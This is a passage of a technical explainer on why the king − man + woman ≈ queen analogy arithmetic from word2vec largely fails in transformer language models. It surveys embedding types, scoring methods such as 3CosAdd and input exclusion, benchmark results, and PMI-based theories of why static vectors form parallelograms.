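# Why the word2vec analogy arithmetic (king − man + woman ≈ queen) mostly fails in large language models

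## What the analogy claim says, and which vectors in a transformer it could be about

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer model of language. In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found that adding and subtracting these vectors could complete analogies. For example, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* gave a vector close to the one for *queen*. Mikolov's group at Google released word2vec, a program for learning word vectors, that year, and this analogy became the best-known example of what it could do.

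Large language models also turn words into vectors, and popular accounts often apply the analogy result to them. For example, Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* describes the 4,096 numbers that Meta's Llama 3 uses to represent each word. It then cites king − man + woman ≈ queen as a famous example of word arithmetic, without indicating that the result came from a different kind of model.

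The arithmetic mostly fails when tried directly on large language models. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) ran it on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a standard collection of word pairs. They used vectors from the last layer of Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The right word ranked first 14.5% of the time, compared with 32.3% for word2vec and 34.8% for GloVe, a similar method from 2014.

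Filtered or weaker versions of the claim hold up better. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) reports 47% accuracy on countries and capitals with unaltered vectors from the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, and 80% after a transformation that brings out the information about meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) reports that in the same model's output layer, the differences between paired words point in roughly the same direction for 26 of 27 relations. These results aren't directly comparable, because Mahajan and colleagues searched about 80,000 words for each answer, Feucht and colleagues searched only the words in the task, and Park and colleagues did not search for an answer.

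### The arithmetic, worked once

Word2vec and GloVe produce static word vectors, meaning that each word has one vector that stays the same in every context. An offset is the difference between two of these vectors, such as *woman* minus *man*. In an invented example, each vector has only two numbers, the first rising with royalty and the second with femaleness, and *man* is at (1, −2), *woman* at (1, 2), *king* at (4, −2) and *queen* at (4, 2). The offset from *man* to *woman* is (0, 4), and adding it to *king* gives (4, 2), which is exactly the vector for *queen*. The offset from *king* to *queen* is also (0, 4), so the four words form the corners of a parallelogram. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually nobody can say what any single number represents.

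With real vectors the sum practically never lands exactly on a word, so researchers need a rule for what counts as a hit. The usual rule is the nearest-neighbour test: compute the point, compare it with the vector of every candidate word, and return the closest. Closeness normally means cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length plays no part in it. *Predicting drug-gene relations via analogy tasks with word embeddings* (2024), which applies the same arithmetic to pharmacology, puts the test compactly: find the word *w* that maximises cos(*king* − *man* + *woman*, *w*). Most versions also forbid the three question words as answers, a rule that matters a good deal for the scores.

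An analogy can pass this test even if its four words don't form a parallelogram, and can fail even if the two offsets point in the same direction, depending on which other words lie nearby. If we add a fifth word to the toy model, *princess* at (3, 2), and move *queen* to (5, 3), the offset from *king* to *queen* becomes (1, 5), which differs from (0, 4) in both length and direction. *Queen* still ranks first, with a cosine of 0.997 to the computed point against 0.992 for *princess*. If *queen* is at (4, 3) instead, its offset from *king* is (0, 5), which is parallel to (0, 4) but longer. Its cosine drops to 0.984, and *princess* ranks first.

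### One word's path through a transformer

Llama-2, like the GPT models, is a decoder-only transformer, a network that predicts what comes next in a text, with each position drawing only on itself and the text before it. Given the text "Long live the king", the model first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector, called its input embedding, in a table. At this stage, *king* has the same vector as it would in a chess manual.

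The vector then passes through the layers. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, write the process compactly. The input embedding is h⁰, and layer *i* adds something to what it receives:

hⁱ⁺¹ = hⁱ + Fⁱ(hⁱ).

The function F contains the attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier positions, so from the first layer on, the vector at *king* depends on "Long live the" as well as on *king*. These context-dependent vectors are the hidden states. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to the configuration file of a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

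After the last layer the model has to turn a hidden state into a prediction. It holds an output vector, or unembedding, for each of the 32,000 tokens. The dot product of the final hidden state with a token's unembedding is that token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one, so that one token gains only as others lose. In the notation of Park and colleagues,

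P(y|x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where *x* is the text so far, λ(x) is the final hidden state and γ(y) is the unembedding of token *y*. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the sum of the same expression over all tokens gives the probability itself. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. (Park and colleagues call λ(x) an "embedding". It is a different thing from the input embedding, and readers who confuse the two will take their results to be about the wrong end of the model.)

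For the analogy claim, it matters that the final hidden state at the position of *king* is used to predict the token after *king*. Training optimizes it for that prediction, and the formula doesn't require it to be a good summary of what *king* means.

### Four candidates for "the vector of a word"

Word2vec training produces two tables of vectors, but users normally keep only one and test the analogy on that. A transformer has at least four sets of vectors that could be tested, and researchers have tried all four.

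In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) computed *king* − *man* + *woman* with a language model's input embeddings and listed the 40 nearest tokens, leaving out any that contained "king", "woman" or "women". The list included *queen* and *girl*, but *queen* was not first. Guha takes the presence of *queen* as support for the idea that models store concepts as directions. The support is thin because *queen* may well be close to *king* before any arithmetic. If so, its place in the top 40 does not show that subtracting *man* and adding *woman* moved the point towards it.

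| Vectors | Where they occur | Same in every context? | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Before the first layer | Yes | *Queen* in the nearest 40, not first (Guha) |
| Middle hidden states | After a layer partway through | No | 47% on capitals, 80% after filtering (Feucht and colleagues) |
| Final hidden states | After the last layer | No | 14.5% on BATS (Mahajan and colleagues) |
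| Unembeddings | At the output layer | Yes | Shared direction for 26 of 27 relations (Park and colleagues) |

Input embeddings and unembeddings are the most similar to word2vec's vectors, since each token has exactly one of each. In Llama-2, the hidden state for *king* depends on the text it appears in, so the experimenter has to choose the text. Mahajan and colleagues fed in each word alone and, where the model split it into several tokens, averaged their final hidden states. Feucht and colleagues put a fixed phrase in front, such as "She travelled to" for cities and countries, and kept the hidden state of the word's last token. Without a phrase, accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because a currency name like "real" is hard to recognise out of context.

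### Models with one table and models with two

Some models, called tied, use the same vectors for input embeddings and unembeddings. Untied models learn a separate table for each. The main benefit of tying is a smaller model. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) that the two tables make up 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of research models, but only 9% in the 2.8-billion version.

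Small models therefore tend to tie the two embedding tables, while large ones tend to keep them separate. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3 models share one table at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Lopardo and colleagues note that the versions from 8 billion up have two. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes the same split, with a shared table at 3 billion parameters and separate ones at 8 and 14 billion. But Google's Gemma 2 shares one table at 9 billion parameters, and Pythia has separate tables at every size.

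Llama-2-7B, the model used in several of the main analogy experiments, is untied; its configuration file turns off the shared table. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are also untied, while GPT-2 and the small Llama 3.2 models are tied. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted 101 tied and 190 untied models among 291 open model repositories. Many of those repositories are variants of the same few base models, so the count is a better guide to what people download than to what designers prefer.

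In an untied model, an analogy result for the input embeddings may not hold for the unembeddings. A success in one table would carry over if the other were simply a rotated or stretched copy, because any linear map turns an exact parallelogram into another exact parallelogram (or flattens it). But Lopardo and colleagues found that the two tables were not related this way in an untied OLMo model with about a billion parameters. The average cosine between a token's input and output vectors was 0.012, nearly a right angle, and it rose only to 0.574 after they fitted the best linear map from one table to the other. Whether a parallelogram holds among Llama-2's unembeddings is therefore weak evidence of whether it holds among its input embeddings.

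Lopardo and colleagues also compared the shared table of a tied OLMo model with both tables of the untied one, again after fitting a linear map. The shared table matched the output table better (0.719) than the input table (0.525). They trace this to training, because about 70% of the learning signal that reached the shared table in the first thousand steps came from the output side. The "input embeddings" of GPT-2, which is also tied, are therefore largely shaped by prediction, and results from testing them may not hold for the input embeddings of Llama-2, which is untied.

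### Three claims behind one example

People cite *king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen* to support at least three different claims, and one of them can be true of a model when the others are not.

The strictest version of the claim is the exact parallelogram, in which *queen* − *king* equals *woman* − *man* in both direction and length. Feucht and colleagues set out to test this equation, and Mahajan and colleagues use it in the form f(b) − f(a) + f(c) ≈ f(d). Both score it with the nearest-neighbour test, which is only a proxy for the equation, as the toy model showed.

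A weaker claim is that the offsets of related pairs share a direction but vary in length. Park and colleagues define this precisely for unembeddings. The cone of a vector *v* is the set of its positive multiples, Cone(v) = {αv : α > 0}. A vector *v* linearly represents a concept such as male⇒female if its cone contains γ(*queen*) − γ(*king*), γ(*woman*) − γ(*man*), and the offset of every other such pair. The multiplier α can differ between pairs, as in the toy model with *queen* at (4, 3), where it was 4 for one pair and 5 for another. It must be positive because a reversed offset would mean female⇒male. The parallelogram also requires α to be the same for every pair. In practice, even the weaker definition holds only approximately. Park and colleagues found that related pairs in Llama-2-7B align with their concept's average direction much better than random pairs do, which still allows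 considerable variation among the related pairs.

They also separate this from two other meanings of "linear representation". One is that a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state can reveal, say, whether the next word will be French or English. The other is that adding a suitable vector to the hidden state can switch the output from one language to the other. Neither requires the offsets of word pairs to have equal lengths.

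The remaining claim is about behaviour, that the model answers *queen* when asked what is to *woman* as *king* is to *man*. A correct answer is weak evidence about the geometry of any one set of vectors, because the question passes through every layer and the layers can combine its words in ways that addition cannot. Feucht and colleagues tested the arithmetic and the model's prompted answers separately. For the prompted answers, they gave Llama-2-7B five worked examples of a relation and asked it to complete a sixth. On capital cities, the arithmetic matched the model's prompted accuracy with the transformed vectors but fell well short with unaltered ones.

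For some relations, it is logically impossible for a single offset to work. Feucht and colleagues give opposites as an example. If the same offset turned *possible* into *impossible* and *impossible* back into *possible*, adding it twice would change nothing. The offset would then be zero, and the two words would have the same vector. A model that can name the opposite of either word must therefore do something other than add one fixed offset.

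## The 2013 result and how it was scored

The king–queen arithmetic was found in a language model's word vectors before word2vec. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig, 2013) used vectors from a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word, carries a running state forward and predicts the next word. Each word's vector was an input to the network's hidden layer. These vectors were the closest 2013 equivalent of a modern language model's input embeddings, so training on next-word prediction does not rule out the analogy result altogether.

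Mikolov, Yih and Zweig trained the network on 320 million words of broadcast news and tested it on 8,000 grammar questions, such as "*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to what?" The questions covered plurals, possessives, verb tenses and degrees of comparison. Vectors of 80 numbers gave the right answer 16.2% of the time, and vectors of 640 numbers 34.7%. Joining the vectors of several networks raised this to 39.6%. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of word counts, scored at most 16.5%. The *king* and *queen* analogy was an illustration and was not part of this test.

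For relations of meaning, the 2013 paper used a separate task, ranking a given list of word pairs by how well each fits a relation such as *king* : *crown*. In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) found that the paper had used a different formula for this task without mentioning it, and checked this with its authors. The formula, which they call PairDirection, compares only the directions of the two offsets. The semantic half of the original evidence therefore tested for a shared direction, while the grammatical half used the nearest-neighbour test.

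Direction alone works poorly for searching a vocabulary. When Levy and Goldberg used PairDirection to pick answers from about 190,000 words, they got 14.5% of the questions in a standard test set right with word2vec vectors, compared with 62.7% using the usual formula. They point out that searching from *king* by direction alone is likely to lead to feminine words, but not necessarily to royal ones.

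### Next-word predictors and skip-gram

The word2vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* by Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), introduced two simpler networks with no hidden layer. The continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW) averages the vectors of the words around a gap to predict the missing word. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle.

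The paper also introduced a larger test, which later researchers call the Google analogy test set. It has 8,869 semantic questions, on capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and male–female pairs, and 10,675 syntactic ones, on plurals, comparatives, verb forms and so on. Only an exact match with the expected word counts, so a synonym is a mistake. Mikolov and colleagues compared four architectures on the same 320 million words, with 640 numbers per vector:

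| Model | What it predicts | Semantic | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | The next word, from the text so far | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network | The next word, from the previous eight | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | The middle word, from words on both sides | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | Words on both sides, from the middle word | 55% | 59% |

Both next-word predictors did far better on grammatical analogies than on semantic ones, where skip-gram had its big advantage. Predicting only the next word may not explain the low semantic scores, because CBOW sees words on both sides and scored only one point more than the feedforward network on those analogies. Mikolov and colleagues attribute the recurrent network's low scores to its word vectors feeding directly into a non-linear hidden layer.

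The amount of text also mattered. With 1,000 numbers per vector and six billion words of Google News, CBOW's semantic score rose to 57.3% and skip-gram's to 66.1%. A feedforward network trained on the same text with 100 numbers per vector scored 34.2% on semantics and 64.5% on syntax. A larger one would have taken too long to train. The 2013 figures therefore don't show how well a next-word predictor of Llama-2's size should score.

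Even the examples Mikolov and colleagues chose to display would have scored only about 60% under their own exact-match rule. Their list correctly has *Rome* for *Paris* − *France* + *Italy*, but has *plutonium* as the chemical symbol for uranium. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about ten points, which suggests that any single pair's offset is a noisy estimate of the relation.

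### 3CosAdd and the barred words

Levy and Goldberg named the usual form of the nearest-neighbour test 3CosAdd. If *a* is to *a′* as *b* is to what, the answer is the word *x* that maximises

cos(x, b − a + a′), with x not equal to a, a′ or b.

The condition at the end is input exclusion. In the standard example *a* is *man*, *a′* is *woman* and *b* is *king*.

If every word vector has length 1, the rule reduces to a sum of ordinary word similarities. The cosine is the dot product of *x* with the computed point, divided by the point's length. That length is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking, and the winner is the word with the highest value of

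cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a′).

3CosAdd picks a word that resembles *king* and *woman* but not *man*, and one large similarity can decide the result. Levy and Goldberg give the example "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?" Their word2vec vectors produced *Mosul* instead of *Iraq*, because *Mosul* is much closer to *Baghdad* (0.755 against 0.631), and this outweighed *Iraq*'s small advantage on the other two terms. They proposed multiplying and dividing the similarities instead of adding and subtracting them, a rule they call 3CosMul, which raised the score on the Google set from 62.7% to 66.7%.

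Mikolov and colleagues noted in a parenthesis that they "discard the input question words during this search". The standard word2vec code and gensim, a widely used Python library, also do this by default. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot point this out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) and suspect that many people who repeat the famous examples don't know about the exclusion.

### Why *king* usually beats *queen*

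In an invented example, each word's vector has four numbers. The first is higher for royal words, and the second is higher for female words. The third represents any other difference between *king* and *queen*, and the fourth represents any other difference between *man* and *woman*.

| Word | Vector | Cosine to *king* − *man* + *woman* |
|---|---|---|
| *king* | (8, −2, −3, 0) | 0.74 |
| *queen* | (8, 2, 3, 0) | 0.63 |
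| *woman* | (0, 2, 0, 3) | 0.57 |
| *girl* | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 0.47 |
| *man* | (0, −2, 0, −3) | −0.57 |

The computed point is (8, 2, −3, 6), and the nearest word is *king*. *Queen* becomes the nearest word only after input exclusion removes *king*. *Queen* was already the nearest neighbour of *king* before any arithmetic, with a cosine of 0.66, and adding the offset moved the point slightly away from *queen*.

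The two offsets in this example, (0, 4, 0, 6) and (0, 4, 6, 0), have the same length but point in rather different directions, with a cosine of 0.31. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, derive how similar the offsets have to be for *queen* to win. Let *o* be the offset from *man* to *woman* and *p* the offset from *king* to *queen*. If *king* and *queen* have equal lengths, *queen* is closer to the computed point when

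o · p > |p|² / 2.

If *o* and *p* also have equal lengths, the condition is cos(*o*, *p*) > 0.5, or an angle of less than 60 degrees. This means the offset has to move the point more than halfway from *king* towards *queen*. In real word2vec vectors, the offsets of related pairs are seldom that similar. Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.3 for inflections such as plurals and verb endings, and less for other kinds of relation.

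In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) ran the Google set without excluding the input words from the possible answers, using skip-gram vectors he had trained on Wikipedia and web text. The word nearest to the computed point was the input in the position of *king* in 93% of cases and the input in the position of *woman* in another 5%. Nissim and colleagues repeated the test with Google's released vectors. Accuracy was 74% with the exclusion and 21% without it, and most of the lost answers were of the form *man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *king*. With 3CosMul, an alternative scoring formula, accuracy fell less, from 75% to 47%.

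Researchers differ on the cause. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, suggested that the offset is usually too small to move the point away from *b*. Fournier and colleagues measured the offsets and found them about as long as the word vectors, so the problem is their direction.

Linzen acknowledges that a person solving the puzzle would also rule out the three question words. Input exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to answer analogies, but it makes the score a bad measure of whether the four words form a parallelogram. It has also misled people about social bias. Asked what is to *she* as *doctor* is to *he*, Google's vectors return *nurse*, a result often cited as evidence of sexism in the vectors. Nissim and colleagues found that the answer without the exclusion is *doctor*. (They don't dispute that word vectors contain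 human biases, only that analogies are a good way to detect them.)

### How much of the score needs the offset

The Google set has the same weakness as Guha's test, which is that *queen* may lie close to *king* anyway. To measure this, Linzen compared 3CosAdd with simpler methods that don't use the full offset, all of which exclude the question words as answers. One returns the nearest neighbour of *b* and ignores the other two words. Another returns the word nearest to *a′* + *b*, without subtracting *a*. A third subtracts the offset instead of adding it.

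On average, 3CosAdd got 60% right, 36 points more than the nearest neighbour of *b* and 29 points more than *a′* + *b*. So about half of the score could be reached without subtracting anything. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone got 70%, and applying the offset in reverse still got 45%, so these questions mostly test whether a plural lies close to its singular. But the simple methods did poorly on superlatives, which makes *big* : *biggest* better evidence that the offset itself encodes the relation.

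Linzen also reversed the questions. If adding an offset to *Athens* gives *Greece*, subtracting it from *Greece* should give *Athens*, so accuracy should stay the same. It fell by 11 points on average, and from 90% to 53% for the capitals of well-known countries. The drop for American cities, from 69% to 17%, is less surprising because many cities share a state, and no single offset can lead from *Illinois* to each of its cities. Across relations, the change in accuracy under 3CosAdd had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in accuracy when the nearest neighbour of *b* was used as the answer.

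The mix of questions also inflates the method's score. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, note that capitals make up 57% of the Google set's semantic questions. They built BATS to be more balanced, with 40 relations of 50 word pairs each, split equally among inflections (*student* : *students*), derivations (*happy* : *happiness*), encyclopedic facts (*Athens* : *Greece*) and lexicographic relations such as synonyms and opposites. The same GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS, so a transformer's BATS score may look low beside the 2013 figures partly because the test is harder.

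Rogers and colleagues used BATS to check how the score depends on the distance between *b* and the right answer. With GloVe vectors, 3CosAdd got 1.3% right when the cosine between the two was below 0.1, and 85.5% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9. The rise was nearly the same with word2vec. Some of the rise may be because inflected forms are both close together and regular, so the figures don't prove that closeness alone produces the correct answers. But *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (Montalvão, 2022), which used GloVe vectors and two test sets, also concluded that closeness gives much more information about the answer than the analogy does.

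Even for a simple relation, the offset can vary between word pairs. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from *marry* to *remarry* using ten example pairs. The pair *apply* and *reapply* worked, but the other nine produced *marries*, *marrying*, *eloped*, *betrothed* or *fiancée*, which usually beat *remarry* by a small margin. The starting word and the target were the same each time, so the errors must come from differences among the offsets.

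The vectors contain more information than 3CosAdd recovers. Rogers and colleagues also tested LRCos, a method that trains a classifier to recognise the kind of word wanted, such as a female person, and then returns the word of that kind most similar to *king*. LRCos scored 44.3% on BATS, compared with 26.1% for 3CosAdd on the same vectors. Allowing the question words as answers reduced 3CosAdd's score to 6.0% but hardly changed LRCos's.

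### What survives in static vectors

Offsets that are too different to pass the nearest-neighbour test may still be more similar than expected by chance. Testing this requires a suitable baseline, because countries cluster in one region of the vector space and capitals in another, so an offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction, even *France* to *Beijing*. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the real pairs with shuffled ones, in which each first word is matched with the second word of a different pair from the same relation. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two real offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means that the real offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones.

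These are their results for word2vec on BATS:

| Relations | Accuracy, question words barred | Accuracy, question words allowed | Average cosine between offsets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.851 |
| Derivations | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.539 |

Inflections pass clearly. Derivations have low accuracy but a real regularity that 3CosAdd mostly misses. The encyclopedic relations are the reverse case: they score higher than derivations on the standard test, but the correct pairs are barely more parallel than shuffled ones. (Their accuracy doesn't fall when the question words are allowed because some of those words are correct answers. If *snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what, the answer is *white* again.)

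Offsets between deliberately mismatched encyclopedic categories were more parallel, at 0.260, than the real ones. Much of the apparent shared direction is therefore a direction from one class of words to another. For the same reason, Park and colleagues' comparison of related pairs in Llama-2 with random pairs of words can't distinguish a class-to-class direction from one that links each word to its own partner.

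Accuracy also varies widely between relations. On the Google set, Levy and Goldberg's word2vec vectors got 86% of comparatives and 76% of male–female pairs right with 3CosMul, but only 24% of adverbs (*rapid* : *rapidly*) and 15% of currencies. In *Rotate King to get Queen*, Ethayarajh (2019) used a more generous method with GloVe vectors, averaging the offset over all the pairs in a relation, including the pair under test. Male–female pairs and superlatives reached 91%, but currencies only 27%. Gladkova and colleagues tested a model based on word counts on the harder relations in BATS. At every context window size, it got no questions right about animals' shelters (*fox* : *den*) or the suffix *-less*.

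Scores for capitals are harder to interpret. They are among the highest of any relation, at 91% for well-known countries in Levy and Goldberg's test. But Linzen found that when word2vec was trained on a wide window of surrounding words, *a′* + *b*, without subtracting *a*, accounted for much of the score.

A transformer that fails on currencies, synonyms or animals' shelters is therefore no worse than word2vec on those relations. Poor results on inflections would be a real difference. Fournier and colleagues ran the same tests on the token vectors of GPT-2, an early transformer, which got 11.9% of inflections right, compared with 68.6% for word2vec. GPT-2 did better than word2vec on derivations, with 35.9% against 15.8%.

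## Why training on co-occurrence produces the parallelogram

Word2vec learns only from how often words occur near each other in text, so any regularity in its offsets must come from those counts. Several groups have worked out how the counts could produce a parallelogram. Their explanations concern static word vectors, and most address the exact parallelogram rather than the weaker regularity of a shared direction.

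### One yes-or-no decision per pair

Skip-gram predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. It gives each word a word vector, used when the word is in the middle, and a context vector, used when it is a neighbour. In the basic version, a softmax turns the dot products of word and context vectors into probabilities, so raising one neighbour's probability lowers the others'. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) considered this impractical because every prediction involves a sum over the whole vocabulary. They proposed negative sampling, which needs less computation.

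Suppose *king* occurs near *crown* in the text. The program takes the dot product of the word vector for *crown* and the context vector for *king*, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns it into a probability that the pair is real. Training adjusts both vectors to raise that probability. The program then draws *k* random words, such as *carrot*, pairs each with *crown*, and adjusts the vectors to lower the probability for those pairs. For a word *w* with an observed neighbour *c*, training maximises

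log σ(w · c) + k · E[log σ(−w · c′)],

where c′ is the context vector of a random word and E is the average over random draws. Mikolov and colleagues found that a *k* of 5 to 20 worked well for small training sets, and 2 to 5 for large ones.

The model therefore classifies each pair separately as yes or no. *King* and *queen* can both be very probable neighbours of *crown*, whereas under a softmax, raising the probability of *king* lowers the combined probability of the other words.

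Training on separate decisions helps with analogies but isn't essential. Mikolov and colleagues compared training methods on the Google analogy test set, using 300 numbers per vector and a billion words of news. Negative sampling, which makes separate decisions, scored 61%. Hierarchical softmax, a faster method that still makes the probabilities sum to one, scored 47%, or 55% when the program skipped many occurrences of very common words.

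### What the dot product approximates

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out which dot products this training aims for. Let #(w, c) be the number of times the pair occurs in the text, #(w) and #(c) the totals for each word, and D the number of pairs altogether. If the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency, it will produce the same pair as a false example about k · #(w) · #(c) / D times. The best prediction sets the odds that the pair is real to the number of real examples divided by the number of false ones. Since the dot product is the logarithm of those odds,

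w · c = log [#(w, c) · D / (#(w) · #(c))] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k.

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))].

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is zero when they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. In an invented corpus of a million pairs, *king* is in 1,000 and *crown* in 500, so chance predicts 0.5 pairs containing both. If the corpus has 20, their PMI is log 40, or 3.69. With *k* = 5 false examples for each real pair, word2vec produces an average of 2.5 false examples of *king* with *crown*. The odds that an example of this pair is real are therefore 20 to 2.5, or 8 to 1, and the ideal dot product is log 8, or 2.08, which equals the PMI minus log 5.

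The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough for each pair's dot product to vary independently of the others. On Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of about 190,000 words and *k* = 5, Levy and Goldberg found that the training objective was 39% away from its optimum with 100 numbers per vector and 7% away with 1,000.

The counts can also produce analogies without training. Levy and Goldberg gave each word a long vector of its PMI values, replacing negative values with zero. These vectors scored 65.5% on the Google set, against 61.9% for their best word2vec vectors. The PMI vectors did worse on the 8,000 grammar questions from 2013, at 44.5% against 62.7%. Levy and Goldberg suspect this is because word2vec gives frequent pairs more weight, and grammar questions depend on common words such as *the* and *will*.

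### The ratio condition

PMI(w, c) can also be written as log p(c|w) − log p(c), where p(c|w) is the share of *w*'s neighbours that are *c*. Subtracting the equation for *queen* from the one for *king* removes both log p(c) and log k:

(*king* − *queen*) · c = log [p(c|*king*) / p(c|*queen*)].

The same holds for *man* and *woman*. Suppose that for every context word *c*

p(c|*king*) / p(c|*queen*) = p(c|*man*) / p(c|*woman*).

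Then the two offsets have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, the offsets are identical, so *king* − *man* + *woman* = *queen*. Conversely, an exact parallelogram implies equal ratios.

The 2014 GloVe paper proposed this condition as an intuition. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved it for skip-gram with negative sampling, assuming that the dot products match the PMI values exactly.

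The invented counts below are per 10,000 neighbours of each word:

| Context word | *king* | *queen* | Ratio | *man* | *woman* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *crown* | 80 | 80 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *he* | 300 | 60 | 5 | 250 | 50 | 5 |
| *pregnant* | 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 2 | 16 | 1/8 |
| *bee* | 1 | 20 | 1/20 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

*Crown* is much more common near the royal words, but it doesn't distinguish the sexes, so the king–queen and man–woman ratios are both 1. *He* and *pregnant* do distinguish them, by the same factor in each pair. *Bee* breaks the condition because of the phrase "queen bee". For an exact parallelogram, *bee* would have to make up 1 in 10,000 of *queen*'s neighbours instead of 20 in 10,000, a mismatch of about 3 in natural logs (ln 20).

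### Distances and paraphrases

The ratio condition involves every context word in the vocabulary. Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a condition that uses only the counts for the four words themselves. They define

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

and show that, under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as csPMI rises. In a parallelogram, opposite sides have equal lengths. So *king* and *queen* must have the same csPMI as *man* and *woman*, *king* and *man* must have the same csPMI as *queen* and *woman*, and the four points must lie in one plane. (These conditions are necessary but not quite sufficient, because four points in a plane can also meet them by forming a crossed, bow-tie shape.)

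This version needs stronger assumptions than the ratio condition. Besides an exact match with PMI, every word must occur near itself at the same rate, and each word's context vector must be a scaled copy of its word vector. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, point out that if word and context vectors were identical, the table of PMI values would have to be positive semi-definite, which it isn't for typical text. The same objection applies to scaled copies.

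Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the prediction with vectors trained on Wikipedia. Across 14 relations in the Google set, accuracy was higher where csPMI varied less between word pairs (correlation −0.70). Capitals of well-known countries had the lowest variance and 95.4% accuracy, while currencies had the highest variance and 9.2% accuracy. But a typical country occurred with its capital about 3,400 times and with its currency only 19 times. Word2vec fits rare pairs less accurately, so rarity may explain the low score for currencies as much as unequal csPMI does.

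Allen and Hospedales start from paraphrase instead. In their account, *king* and *woman* together paraphrase *man* and *queen* together if the words found around the first pair, when both of its words are present, have the same distribution as the words found around the second. They prove that

*queen* = *king* − *man* + *woman* + error,

and split the error into parts. For each context word *c*, the paraphrase error is log [p(c|*man*, *queen*) / p(c|*king*, *woman*)]. The remaining parts, called dependence errors, compare how strongly *king* and *woman* attract or avoid each other with how strongly *man* and *queen* do, both near *c* and in the corpus as a whole.

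For PMI vectors, this equation holds for any four words, including ones that form no analogy. For a given context word, the error terms add up to the mismatch in the ratio condition, which is log 20 for *bee*. The explanation therefore depends on the claim that in real analogies the paraphrase error is small and the dependence errors roughly cancel. Allen and Hospedales also assume that sums of PMI vectors are preserved when the vectors are compressed into a few hundred numbers, and that the corpus is large enough for pairs such as *king* and *woman* to occur together.

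Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs needed for the analogies in BATS occurred within the same five-word window, yet word2vec vectors trained on that text with the same window performed about as well as usual on BATS. For the pairs that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all possible pairs of the 10,000 most common words by how well they paraphrased the first pair of an analogy. The pair that should have matched typically ranked in the millions. Some of this may be sampling noise, since three given words rarely occur together in a corpus of that size, whereas the ratio condition needs only counts of two words at a time. Still, the result leaves little support for the claim that small paraphrase errors explain the successes.

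### Independent attributes

To explain why the ratios match, *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada et al., 2025) proposes that words have attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others.

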